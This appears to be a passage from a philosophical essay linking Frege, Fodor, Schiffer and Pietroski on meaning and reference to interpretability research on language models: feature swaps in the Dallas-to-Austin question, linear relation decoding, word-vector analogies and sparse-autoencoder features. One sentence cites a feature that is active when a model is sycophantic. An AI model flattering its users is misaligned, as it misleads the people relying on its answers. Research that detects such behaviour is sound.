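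A compound representation would also lead to Sacramento after the swap, since replacing Texas with California would make it represent the capital of California. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires a case in which representing the capital of Texas and representing Austin would have different effects.

One such case is a prompt stating that Texas has moved its government to Houston. Suppose a researcher copies an internal state from the original Dallas prompt into this one and asks the model to name the city. The model should still say "Austin" if the internal state represents Austin, but "Houston" if it represents the capital of Texas, whichever city that is.

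Another test would use a capital that the model can't name. People can understand "the capital of Kyrgyzstan" without knowing that it is Bishkek, and can infer that the city is in Kyrgyzstan and probably contains government offices. If a model makes similar inferences about the capital of an invented country, a researcher could look for one internal state responsible for all of them. Replacing the country within that state should change all the inferences together. Such a state would play part of the role Frege gave to sense, because it would have content even though the model had no referent to retrieve.

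### Relations as maps

Frege's function from states to cities has a close counterpart in research on how models store facts. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a simple formula approximates what the model does between reading a subject and producing the answer:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the model's representation of the subject, $W_r$ is a matrix and $b_r$ is a vector, both specific to the relation $r$. The result approximates the representation of the answer. For the relation *plays the instrument*, the formula maps the vector for Miles Davis to the vector for "trumpet", and the vector for Carol Jantsch to the vector for "tuba". Hernandez and colleagues calculated $W_r$ by measuring how small changes to the subject's vector affect the answer's vector. *Linear Relational Decoding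 of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) notes that the formula also reproduces the model's answers for new subjects.

If "capital of" works this way, the relation acts as an operation on the representation of Texas, and the result represents Austin. The result need not preserve information about the input. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, so the vector for "trumpet" alone doesn't show which musician the question was about. A representation with the content *the instrument that Miles Davis plays* would have to keep that information.

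However, the formula fits only some relations, and the subject's representation may already contain the answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) predicts on theoretical grounds that a subject's vector contains the answer to each relation as a component that a linear map can extract. In tests on real models, with subjects held back from training, such maps ranked the right answer far above chance. Their average score was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films, where 1 means the right answer always comes first. The signal was much weaker in the models' input embeddings than in the middle and late layers, so the models seem to add most of this information while processing the subject.

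*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) proposes that the formula works better for some relations than others depending on how well the subject's representation already encodes the relevant attribute. If so, the model would have Austin available by the time it had processed "Texas", and "capital" would only select it from other facts about the state. This is still a function from Texas to Austin, but it is even weaker evidence that the model combines two contents into a third.

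### Hidden intermediate steps

If the representation of California already contains Sacramento, the swap in the Dallas experiment might have worked by inserting the answer directly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to output "spider" now or later. To swap two words, they measured how much of each direction was present and exchanged the amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

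The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not contain the word "spider", but the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether "ant" was just bringing "6" along with it, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. This is good evidence against a hidden, ready-made "6", but the representation of an ant could still include the number of legs in some other form, which the rest of the question then selects.

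Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked. So the same representation of a country serves as input to different operations, as a constituent should. Swaps were less consistent across other kinds of concept. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly.

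*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automatic method found a group of features for that step in 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely and doubling its strength made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the Dallas question. When they steered a group of features labelled "capital city first token", the model's top answer became "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Steering can evidently remove the request for a capital while leaving the state in place, so the two are at least partly separate in the model.

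Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, traced where this happens in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere, and they analysed only those correct answers. In most of its errors, the model gave the intermediate step as its answer, such as Florida instead of Tallahassee for a question about Tampa.

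In the US questions, the J-lens typically shows the state at the city's name from layer 7. At the last word of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, it shows the state at layer 23 and the capital at layer 27 (all three layers are medians). Swapping the state in layer 21 at the city's name gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. Swapping the city, Dallas for Oakland, worked in only 65%. Swapping the state at the last word worked in at most 8%, although the J-lens shows "Texas" there too. On the Dallas question, this last swap made the model answer "California". A representation can therefore be present at a position without contributing to the answer in the way its label suggests.

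For cities outside the US, the capital usually appeared at the last word no later than the country did. Zahedi and colleagues say a memorized shortcut would produce this pattern. But swapping the country at the city's name still redirected the answer in 98% of pairs, so a shortcut that bypasses the country can't be the whole explanation.

Zahedi and colleagues also copied whole activations from the Oakland question into the Dallas one. Up to layer 24, the answer changed only if they copied the activation at the city's name, and from layer 25 only if they copied the one at the last word. In most US questions, then, the last position determines the answer about two layers before the J-lens shows the capital there, and it does so through something other than the direction for the state's name. That might be "Austin" in a form the J-lens can't yet detect, information about Texas along other directions,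 or a compound representation of the capital of Texas, which the J-lens would miss because it has directions only for single tokens. Copying the layer-25 activation into the prompt about Houston would help decide between these possibilities.

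## Schiffer's thought experiment: understanding without a compositional theory of meaning

The number sixty does not contain six or fifty, and Austin does not contain Texas, but the parts of these representations still refer, since "6" names a number and "Texas" names a state. In *Remnants of Meaning* (1987), the philosopher Stephen Schiffer raised the separate question of whether parts need referents at all. He described Harvey, an imaginary man who understands English although nothing in his head assigns referents to English words.

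### Fodor on reference in thought

Schiffer's main opponent was Fodor, who held that people think in an inner language, Mentalese, whose sentences are physical states of the brain. On this view, believing that dogs bark means having a Mentalese sentence with that content in one's "belief box", which stands for whatever role in the mind makes a sentence a belief rather than a desire. The simple symbols of Mentalese refer to things and properties, and their reference, together with the grammar, determines what a whole sentence is about.

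English words refer because people use them to refer. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, explains that mental symbols can't acquire reference this way. Nobody deliberately uses the symbols in their own brain, and an inner reader who did would need a mind with its own symbols. Fodor avoided this regress by arguing that Mentalese sentences affect thought without anyone having to understand them. He tried to explain how mental symbols refer to things by their causal connections to those things, but conceded in 1985 that nobody yet had an adequate account.

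Fodor thought that only compositional content could explain why thought is productive and systematic, and he and Pylyshyn used the same argument against neural-network models of the mind. In 2001 he added that thought is compositional but language is not. *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?* (Krempel 2019) sets out his reasoning. Someone who says "It is three o'clock" after lunch expresses the thought that it is three in the afternoon, here and now, but no word in the sentence corresponds to "afternoon". Fodor took compositionality to require that the constituents of a sentence straightforwardly match those of its content, which is much closer to Building than to functional determination. English doesn't meet that requirement, and he thought that whatever has content in its own right must be compositional, so he concluded that English must get its content from thought.

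Krempel objects that this argument is circular because one of its premises, that the content of a sentence is the content of the thought it expresses, is already close to the conclusion. She adds that Fodor had argued for compositional thought by analogy with compositional language, so he undermined his own case when he gave up compositional language. Lenny Clapp, in *Is even thought compositional?* (2012), argues that thought faces the same problem as language. For example, someone who has never heard of time zones can think that it is three o'clock, and it is hard to see what in their head would stand for the zone. Clapp concludes that anyone who rejects the compositionality of language for Fodor's reasons should also reject the compositionality of thought.

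Even if mental symbols refer, their referents don't determine a thought's content. Dale (1996), in *The Theory of Meaning*, points out that a theory of truth for English implies that "Snow is white" is true just in case snow is white. It also implies that the sentence is true just in case snow is white and 2 + 2 = 4, but the sentence doesn't mean that. Frege's point that "Cicero" and "Tully" differ in meaning even though they name the same man also applies to mental symbols. Content therefore requires something besides reference, and Schiffer asks whether it requires reference at all.

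### Harvey

Harvey thinks in Mentalese and has a belief box. He also has a device that translates between English and Mentalese. Suppose that Eleanor tells him that Wittgenstein is clever (the example is Dale's):

1. Harvey hears the sounds and forms an inner representation of the English sentence "Wittgenstein is clever".
2. The device applies rules that concern only the form of expressions. An invented rule might be to write symbol 17 for "Wittgenstein" and symbol 402 for "is clever".
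3. The output is a Mentalese sentence. It means that Wittgenstein is clever, but the device makes no use of this fact.
4. Another routine puts the Mentalese for "Eleanor said that" in front of the sentence.
5. The longer sentence goes into Harvey's belief box, and he now believes that Eleanor said that Wittgenstein is clever.

Harvey has understood her, although his device contains no axiom that "Wittgenstein" refers to Wittgenstein. The usual explanation would be that he unconsciously knows a semantic theory that includes this axiom. He can still understand sentences he has never heard before, because the rules apply to new combinations of words. To speak, he runs the process in reverse, starting from a Mentalese sentence about what he wants to tell someone.

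Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, recount the objection that translation doesn't amount to understanding, since someone with a manual for translating Greek into Latin may understand neither language. But the owner of the manual has to read the Latin, whereas Harvey thinks in Mentalese and never has to read it. Lepore's own objection is more serious. He says that a hearer like Harvey might be "clueless" about why he believes that Eleanor said one thing and not another, while ordinary hearers have a reason, namely what her words mean. Balcarras (2023), in *Is meaning cognized?*, admits that translation doesn't explain what justifies a hearer's beliefs, but says that unconscious knowledge of a semantic theory doesn't either.

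Balcarras defends a version of Harvey's device as an account of real speakers. Robert Matthews had argued that any device that matches sentences with their meanings thereby applies a semantic theory. Balcarras answers that many theories assign the same meanings to every sentence but different meanings to the words, and a speaker can't be applying all of them. He also observes that people grasp "Goats eat cans" at once but struggle to say what "snake next to him" means, although a semantic theory would assign a meaning to each. This second point is weaker than it looks, since people must process that phrase somehow to understand new sentences that contain it. Balcarras grants that any such device would have to be compositional to some degree.

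Chomsky objected that understanding includes seeing what follows from a sentence. If John persuaded Mary to take her medicine, then Mary came to intend to take it, and a translation device doesn't seem to explain how a hearer knows this. Balcarras replies that the hearer can rely on what he knows about persuasion. A German speaker who knows no English also knows that persuading someone to do something involves their coming to intend to do it.

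### From English to Mentalese

Harvey's case shows, at most, that people can understand English without using an assignment of referents to its words. This removes a common reason for thinking that English has a compositional semantics, but it doesn't show that English lacks one. Schiffer argued for that claim separately, mainly on the grounds that no compositional theory could deal with verbs such as "believes".

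Fodor accepted much of the Harvey story. Johnson and Lepore quote his remark that "English has no semantics", by which he meant that English has only the semantics it inherits from Mentalese. He thought this was enough to answer Schiffer. If Mentalese has a compositional semantics and a finite set of rules translates English into Mentalese, then combining the two gives a compositional semantics for English. So the dispute is about whether Mentalese has a compositional semantics.

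Schiffer's alternative for Mentalese is what he calls compositional supervenience. One property supervenes on others if it cannot vary unless they do. In Dale's presentation, a function $f$ assigns a physical property to every Mentalese expression $e$. If $e$ has the grammatical structure $t$ and the parts $e_1, \ldots, e_n$, then

$$f(e) = g_t\big(f(e_1), \ldots, f(e_n)\big)$$

where $g_t$ is the operation that goes with structure $t$. This has the same form as the equation for functional determination, but its values are physical properties instead of meanings. Pretend that "dogs bark" is a Mentalese sentence and that $f$ assigns it the property $\Phi$. Having a sentence with $\Phi$ in the belief box is then sufficient for believing that dogs bark. A finite list of words and structures covers every other sentence in the same way, which Schiffer takes to explain productivity and systematicity.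 The list doesn't have to include the fact that "dogs" refers to dogs.

Fodor replied that "supervenience without identity is mysterious". If $\Phi$ is the property of meaning that dogs bark, the theory is a compositional theory of meaning. Dale sides with Schiffer, arguing that the same belief might depend on different physical properties in different brains, so $\Phi$ can't be identical to the meaning. Dale also argues that a sentence's having $\Phi$ doesn't logically imply anything about what it means without a further premise connecting the two.

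Dale is right about the logic, but Fodor's worry remains. Replacing "dogs" with "cats" turns a belief about dogs into a belief about cats, whichever sentence the symbol is in. Schiffer's function explains why the physical properties change in a regular way, but not why the contents change with them. Reference would explain the change in contents, because one symbol refers to dogs and the other to cats.

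Ray (1995), in *Thinking in L*, argues against Schiffer's account of thinking in a language on the grounds that anyone who meets its condition for one language also meets it for infinitely many others, which contain the same sentences with arbitrarily different meanings. This is a serious problem for Harvey, since a translation into Mentalese preserves meaning only if the Mentalese sentence has a definite meaning. Antony defends a different approach, saying that Schiffer overlooked the computational theory of mind when he argued that no physical account of the mental works. On that theory, believing something is a computational relation to an inner sentence, but the theory still has to explain where the sentence gets its content. Ray's argument shows that something must determine which of many interpretations of Mentalese is correct, and reference to things outside the head is an obvious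 candidate, though perhaps not the only one.

In *The Things We Mean* (2003), Schiffer still held that the meaning of a sentence could depend on the meanings of its words without a compositional theory that derives the sentence's meaning from theirs. He left more room for such a theory in *Meaning and Formal Semantics in Generative Grammar* (2013), where he says that if speakers have an internally represented grammar of the kind Chomsky describes, then its semantic component is a compositional theory of meaning.

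### Meanings as instructions

Chomsky and Paul Pietroski think that meanings are compositional but not relations between words and things. Stainton (2006), in *Meaning and Reference*, sets out the case for this internalist position without endorsing it. The case is against the view that a semantic theory should assign objects to names, sets of objects to predicates, and truth values or thoughts about the world to sentences.

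One argument is that public words are too poorly defined to have referents. Mandarin and Cantonese count as dialects of one language although their speakers can't understand each other, while Swedish and Danish count as two languages although they are much more alike. Political and cultural history explains this better than linguistics does. It is also unclear whether "forge" is one word or three, since it can mean to fake a document, to shape hot metal, or a furnace. The argument casts doubt on whether public words refer, but it doesn't affect Fodor's view of Mentalese, because Mentalese symbols belong to individual brains.

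A second argument concerns the things that words supposedly refer to. Chomsky pointed out that someone can say London is polluted and ought to be demolished and rebuilt elsewhere. The speaker first treats London as something like air and buildings in a particular place, then as something that could survive the loss of all of them. Chomsky doubted that any object in a scientific description of the world fits both uses. Someone who believes in reference can reply that cities are unusual objects, and that a theory of reference doesn't have to explain what they are.

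In place of referents, Pietroski proposes that a meaning is an instruction for building a thought out of concepts. Balcarras gives a simplified version for "Bears fly":

$$\text{Join}[\text{BEARS}, \text{FLY}]$$

A hearer who follows the instruction fetches the two concepts and joins them. Such instructions are compositional, and even Building seems true of them, since the instruction for the sentence contains those for its words. Keller's numerals are no objection, because they show only that a number doesn't contain the referents of its digits. On this view, referring is something people do when they use words on particular occasions. This suits a sentence like "He bought that yesterday", which is neither true nor false until someone uses it to talk about a particular person, object and day.

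However, a hearer who follows the instruction ends up with the concept BEARS, and whether that concept refers to bears is still an open question. Someone might therefore agree with Pietroski about English and with Fodor about thought.

### Features without referents

The same distinction applies to neural networks. In the Dallas experiment, replacing the Texas features with California features changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". We can describe this result without mentioning states by calling the first group of features A and the second group B. When asked for a capital, the model outputs "Austin" if A is active and "Sacramento" if B is active. Relabeling the features doesn't change our predictions of the model's behavior, just as numbering Harvey's symbols doesn't change his device. Features can therefore combine reliably in a computation whether or not each of them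 refers to anything.

Calling A "Texas" adds a standard of error. Suppose A activates on a passage about Oklahoma oil fields that has nothing to do with Texas. If A represents Texas, the model has misrepresented the passage, but if A is only a component with a certain causal role, responding to oil fields is part of that role and nothing has gone wrong. Researchers need this standard to call a feature's unexpected activity a mistake by the model rather than a fault in their label.

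Crane would doubt that one can even identify the components without considering what they represent. He argues against Stephen Stich, who thought that psychology could treat Mentalese as pure syntax. Fodor defined syntactic properties as those that can be specified without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Crane objects that this definition is too broad, since it also covers the chemical properties of a brain state. He concludes that a language of thought must have semantics as well as syntax.

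Activations present a similar difficulty, because there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum of directions. On the helix, the cosine and sine for period 10 counted as one constituent because together they encode a last digit, so that choice relied on content. Researchers can also choose by intervention, looking for directions that change the output in a regular way when altered. They usually decide which changes to look for by thinking about numbers or states, but the causal result doesn't depend on whether the network refers to those things. Crane's conclusion is therefore harder to resist for the labels than for the directions.

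### Whether language models refer

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that reference isn't essential to meaning. Some words are meaningful but have no referent, and others have the same referent but differ in meaning. They think a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, meaning its relations to other concepts. On this view, knowing that a model was built to predict text isn't enough to tell whether its internal states have meaning. One would have to examine how those states relate to each other. Defending the view requires evidence that these relations resemble the relations among human concepts, and an account of how much resemblance is enough. Giving such an account is a familiar problem for holism about word meaning.

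Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that models may be able to refer to things without direct contact with them. They draw on externalism, the view that a speaker's reference depends partly on facts outside her head. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can refer to him because she picked up the name from other people, whose use of it goes back to him. Models train on text that belongs to the same history. But history isn't enough on its own. If an ant happened to trace "Peano" in the sand, the trail would not refer to anyone. Externalists therefore need a reason to count the model as a participant in the community that uses the name.

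Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied in 2024 as internalists. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, including proper names, but warn against extending it to language in general. An internalist who wanted to credit models with meaning would look for concepts and operations that combine them, and a chain of uses leading back to Peano cannot show that a model has either.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) consider cases in which a model introduces a new name for a new thing, so it can't inherit the name's reference from its training text. They suggest that the model could still refer if it had beliefs and intentions, and that it might have them on theories that attribute attitudes to any system whose behaviour those attitudes explain well. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the observation that models answer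 questions, infer that models know things, and conclude that models have beliefs. Their argument requires that models literally answer questions, which a sceptic will deny.

Even if a model's word "Texas" refers to Texas, a Texas feature may not. No community uses the feature or passes it on, so the argument about "Peano" doesn't apply to it directly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, 2023) relies on theories in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. The paper argues that training on human feedback can give a model's states such functions, because it can reward the model for getting facts about the world right and not only for producing likely text.

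On this account, a researcher who says that a feature refers to Texas needs to show that it carries information about Texas, that the model uses this information, and that training preserved the feature because of that use. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but the researchers did not test why training produced it.

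## Word meanings as sums of features

In the Dallas experiment, features for Texas and for capitals combined to produce the answer to a question. Features might also combine within a single word's vector, so that the vector for "king" is the sum of parts for royalty, maleness, and so on.

The best-known evidence for this is the arithmetic of word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that each relation between words has a characteristic offset, the difference between the two words' vectors.

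In an invented example with two numbers per word, let man be (2, 2), woman (2, 4), king (8, 2) and queen (8, 4). Then

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (8, 2) - (2, 2) + (2, 4) = (8, 4) = \text{queen}$$

The first number acts as a measure of royalty and the second as a measure of gender. The four words are the corners of a parallelogram, in this case a rectangle.

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the result almost never matches a word's vector exactly, so researchers take the nearest word as the answer. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues compiled 19,544 such questions in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). One of their models correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar.

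### Weaknesses of the test

When searching for the nearest word, Mikolov and his co-authors left out the three words in the question. This matters more than it seems. Suppose that queen is at (8, 7) instead of (8, 4). The sum is still (8, 4), which is 3 units from queen but only 2 from king, so the answer is "queen" only if "king" isn't allowed. (The real test compares angles instead of distances, but king is also nearer by that measure.)

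Real vectors usually behave like this. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed every word as an answer, the nearest was the word in the position of "king" in 93% of cases and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5%. With those words excluded, the method can succeed without much help from the offset. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of the word in the "king" position gave the right answer 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction to the offset still gave it 45% of the time. The offset does help somewhat, because with the same vectors the full method scored 60% overall and the nearest neighbour alone scored 24%.

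The exclusion has also distorted research on bias. A program that can't repeat a word from the question can't complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", whatever its vectors. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, argue that such choices have exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others. The offset between "man" and "woman" may not represent gender consistently either. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that the top answer to "man is to apple as woman is to" is "apples".

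Some relations can't be offsets. If adding an offset turned "possible" into "impossible", adding it again would have to give "possible", since each is the opposite of the other. The offset would then have to be zero. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) make this point in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, a study of the language model Llama-2-7b. They also found that offsets work better after removing irrelevant information from the activations. Arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing succeeded 47% of the time on the raw activations, and 80% of the time when they kept mainly the information that certain attention heads use to copy word meanings. Heads that copy exact words were more useful for sums like coding − code + dance = dancing. These scores are somewhat generous because the search covered only the words in each task.

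The parallelogram also has some support from human judgement. Earlier work found that people often complete an analogy with a word that is merely similar to the third term. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, recruited 390 people to rate completions by humans and by six language models. Completions closer to the parallelogram tended to get higher ratings, so the parallelogram may describe good analogies better than it describes how people produce them. Liu and colleagues measured the parallelograms in an older set of word vectors, so their results don't show whether the language models use such arithmetic internally.

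### Why the arithmetic works

Word vectors summarize how often words appear near each other. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, show that analogies form parallelograms in these vectors, assuming that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute independently multiplies how often the word appears near any other word.

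Suppose that being female makes a word four times as likely to appear near "dress", and being royal makes it one and a half times as likely. Taking "man" as the baseline gives:

| Word | Frequency near "dress" | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 4 | 2 |
| king | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| queen | 6 | 2.58 |

The arithmetic works on the logarithms, where 0.58 − 0 + 2 = 2.58, but not on the frequencies themselves, where 1.5 − 1 + 4 is 4.5 instead of 6. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so independent attributes become separate terms in a sum. The same holds for every other neighbouring word, so vectors that summarize the whole table of logarithms form parallelograms. On Wikipedia text, too, Korchinski and colleagues got better results from logarithms than from raw frequencies.

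Their account also explains the puzzling earlier result that the analogies still hold when researchers delete every co-occurrence of pairs such as "king" and "queen". An attribute affects how a word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary, so deleting a few pairs hardly changes the vectors. The model is greatly simplified and leaves out words with several senses, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

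Something similar may happen in networks trained to predict the next word. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), concepts emerge in these networks as the main directions of variation in the statistics of the training text.

These parallelograms are evidence for directions that represent differences in gender and royalty, but they don't show what parts make up any one word's meaning. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) treats a man as a male human, a woman as a female human, a king as a royal male human and a queen as a royal female human. If the vectors are the corresponding sums, the arithmetic works. But it works equally well if "man" has no parts and the other three words add a step for gender, a step for royalty, or both. Adding the same vector to all four words would also preserve the parallelogram.

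### The feature composition view

SAEs seem to provide what the parallelograms leave out, because they break down each activation into a list of features. On what Grindrod calls the *feature composition view*, word meanings in language models consist of such features. The meaning of "king", for example, might consist of *masculine*, *royal*, *leader* and *head of family*. Context could then add and remove features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the representation of "lion" might lose *ferocious* and *large* and gain *cuddly*.

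Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed a similar theory of word meaning in 1963. Their main example was "bachelor", which in its usual sense combines *human* and *male* with never having married. The word can also refer to a young male fur seal without a mate, and that sense shares *male* but not *human*. In their theory, a small set of basic meanings recurs across the whole vocabulary.

Fodor later rejected the theory, complaining that convincing definitions were rare beyond "bachelor" and "vixen", and that children don't seem to learn the basic meanings first and then combine them. Grindrod suggests two replies on behalf of the feature composition view. Definitions may have failed because philosophers treated a basic meaning as either part of a word's meaning or not, whereas a feature can contribute to any degree. Features discovered in a model trained on huge amounts of text would also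 be a new kind of evidence, even if psychology offers little support.

### The argument from reconstruction

One argument for the view is that if an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up certain features, those features must be its parts. Grindrod replies that strips of paper can also be put together to rebuild printed words, yet the strips carry none of the words' meaning.

A defender might call the comparison unfair, because Grindrod cuts the paper at arbitrary places while an SAE searches for directions that let it rebuild each activation from only a few parts. This was the method's original rationale. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) suggested that such a search may recover the network's own features.

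Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reconstruct their data fairly well often miss most of the true features, at least in artificial data where those features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four SAE designs on data generated from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A fairly good reconstruction is clearly weak evidence that an SAE has found the right parts, though a nearly perfect one might be stronger evidence.

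The better evidence for the view comes from steering and from labels that stay accurate on new text. The paper strips have no counterpart to either. If a direction responds to royalty and makes the model talk about royalty, it probably has something to do with what the model represents.

Yet common measures of these two advantages don't separate good dictionaries from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues also built SAEs in which either the directions or the patterns of firing were partly random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random parameters, and in many settings the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. One plausible explanation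 is that even an untrained network's activations depend on which words are in the input, so a unit can respond reliably to a word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

The Dallas result still stands, since replacing specific features there led to a specific new answer. But an average score over thousands of features can't substitute for such experiments. To show that *royal* is part of the meaning of "king", a researcher could weaken the *royal* direction while the model processes the word. The model should then stop inferring that kings live in palaces but still infer that they are men.

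### Four features for "growing"

Grindrod looks at what SAE features are actually like, using an interactive display by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a language model with a single layer. Near the start of *Moby-Dick*, the narrator speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". Only four features are noticeably active at the word "growing":

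| Feature | Strength (% of maximum) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 347 | 45.44 | "grow" and its other forms |
| 3962 | 15.02 | words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" |
| 3139 | 12.43 | words ending in "-ing" |
| 3663 | 8.29 | physical verbs, or verbs related to the body |

The strengths are percentages of a maximum, so they aren't shares of the word's meaning and don't add up to 100.

All four features make some sense. The narrator is talking about himself, and the last feature seems to respond to verbs used with body parts, as in "eyes fluttered shut". But this looks nothing like the analysis of "bachelor". The strongest feature just repeats the word, so the others have little of its meaning left to add. In this sentence "growing" means *becoming*, and none of the labels covers that sense. Grindrod chose the example because it was unusually tidy, which should have favoured the feature composition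 view. Most words activate more features, some of which are hard to interpret as part of the meaning.

A random sample of 25 features from Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, is no more encouraging. It includes features for references to salt, air conditioning systems, the keyword "namespace" in computer code, and legal citations. The philosopher David Chalmers has observed that many features concern word endings, syntax or whole sentences, and that some concern the model's own behaviour. One, for example, is active when the model is sycophantic.

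Features for word endings are a problem for the view only if everything in an activation has to be part of the word's meaning. A language model has to represent spelling and grammar in the same vector, so a defender of the view could claim that only the other features make up the meaning. The separate results for meanings and exact words in Llama-2-7b suggest that the features can be at least partly divided this way. Dividing them wouldn't help with "growing", though, because the feature that remains is "grow".

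The size of the dictionaries is a harder objection to answer. Katz and Fodor's theory was attractive because a few basic meanings would account for many words, but the largest SAE that Grindrod mentions has 34 million features, far more than there are words in English. Larger dictionaries also tend to replace general features with more specific ones, which are less like basic meanings.

### Red without colour

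Fodor also raised what he called the residuum problem. If a meaning consists of several parts, removing one should leave a possible meaning. This works for "bachelor", since removing *male* leaves a human who has never married. But everything red is coloured, so *colour* ought to be part of the meaning of "red", and removing it leaves something that, Fodor wrote, "doesn't seem to be a possible meaning". Whatever distinguishes red from other colours already applies only to coloured things, so if that remainder is enough to pick out red, *colour* adds nothing.

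With vectors, one can always subtract a colour direction from the vector for "red" and get another vector, though the result may not represent anything. After the subtraction, a model might still distinguish red from green but no longer infer that red things are coloured. The remainder would then have a use in the model even if no word could express it. This would answer Fodor only if a part of a meaning doesn't have to be a possible word meaning, and Katz and Fodor's theory gave no reason to expect that.

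Features also vary in strength, which raises a further problem. Grindrod asks what it would mean to halve the strength of *royal* in "king". In the two-number example, king is man plus (6, 0), so halving the royal step gives (5, 2), the point midway between man and king. A person can't literally be half royal. Perhaps the point represents a minor nobleman, but the arithmetic doesn't show that it does.

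The strength might instead measure how confident the model is that someone is royal, or how much royalty matters in the passage. Either reading makes sense of a half-strength feature. Both also fit the results on questions like the one about Dallas, where doubling the strength of the features for a state made the right answer more likely without making the place a state to a greater degree. But confidence and relevance are not parts of what "king" means, since they would vary between passages in which the word has the same meaning. Grindrod doesn't endorse any solution.

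### Holism and countable features

Grindrod concludes that SAE features are not the basic parts of word meanings. He prefers *holism*, the view that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other words. He claims only that holism fits the way language models represent meaning, not that it is true of human language.

The relation Grindrod has in mind is similarity. Language models place words with similar meanings close together. In earlier work with Porter and Hansen, Grindrod argued that a word's meaning depends on its neighbours rather than its exact position. Two models can therefore represent the same meaning with vectors of different lengths, as long as the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. This is their answer to Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who objected that holists can't say when meanings in two different systems are similar. Grindrod now adds features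 to the network of words as further items with their own neighbours.

The fact that similar words lie close together doesn't favour holism over the feature composition view. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, a word is just a list of attributes, and words that share more attributes are closer together. "King" is nearer to "queen" than to "woman" because it differs from "queen" only in gender, but from "woman" in both gender and royalty. So composition from features could produce the similarities that Grindrod takes as basic. His case for holism rests mostly on his evidence that actual SAE features are poor candidates for the parts of word meanings.

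Grindrod also requires the features to be countable, because a network needs separate items to connect. This condition might not hold, since features are directions in a continuous space, and between any two directions there is always a third. He thinks the features are probably countable, because nothing meaningful seems to lie halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. But he allows that meaning may be only partly discrete, since words like "tall" seem to involve continuous thresholds.

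A method that compares meanings by their nearest neighbours needs gaps between features, and a countable set may have none. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, but between any two of them there is another, so no fraction has a nearest neighbour. The example of salt and air conditioning therefore supports requiring gaps rather than countability.

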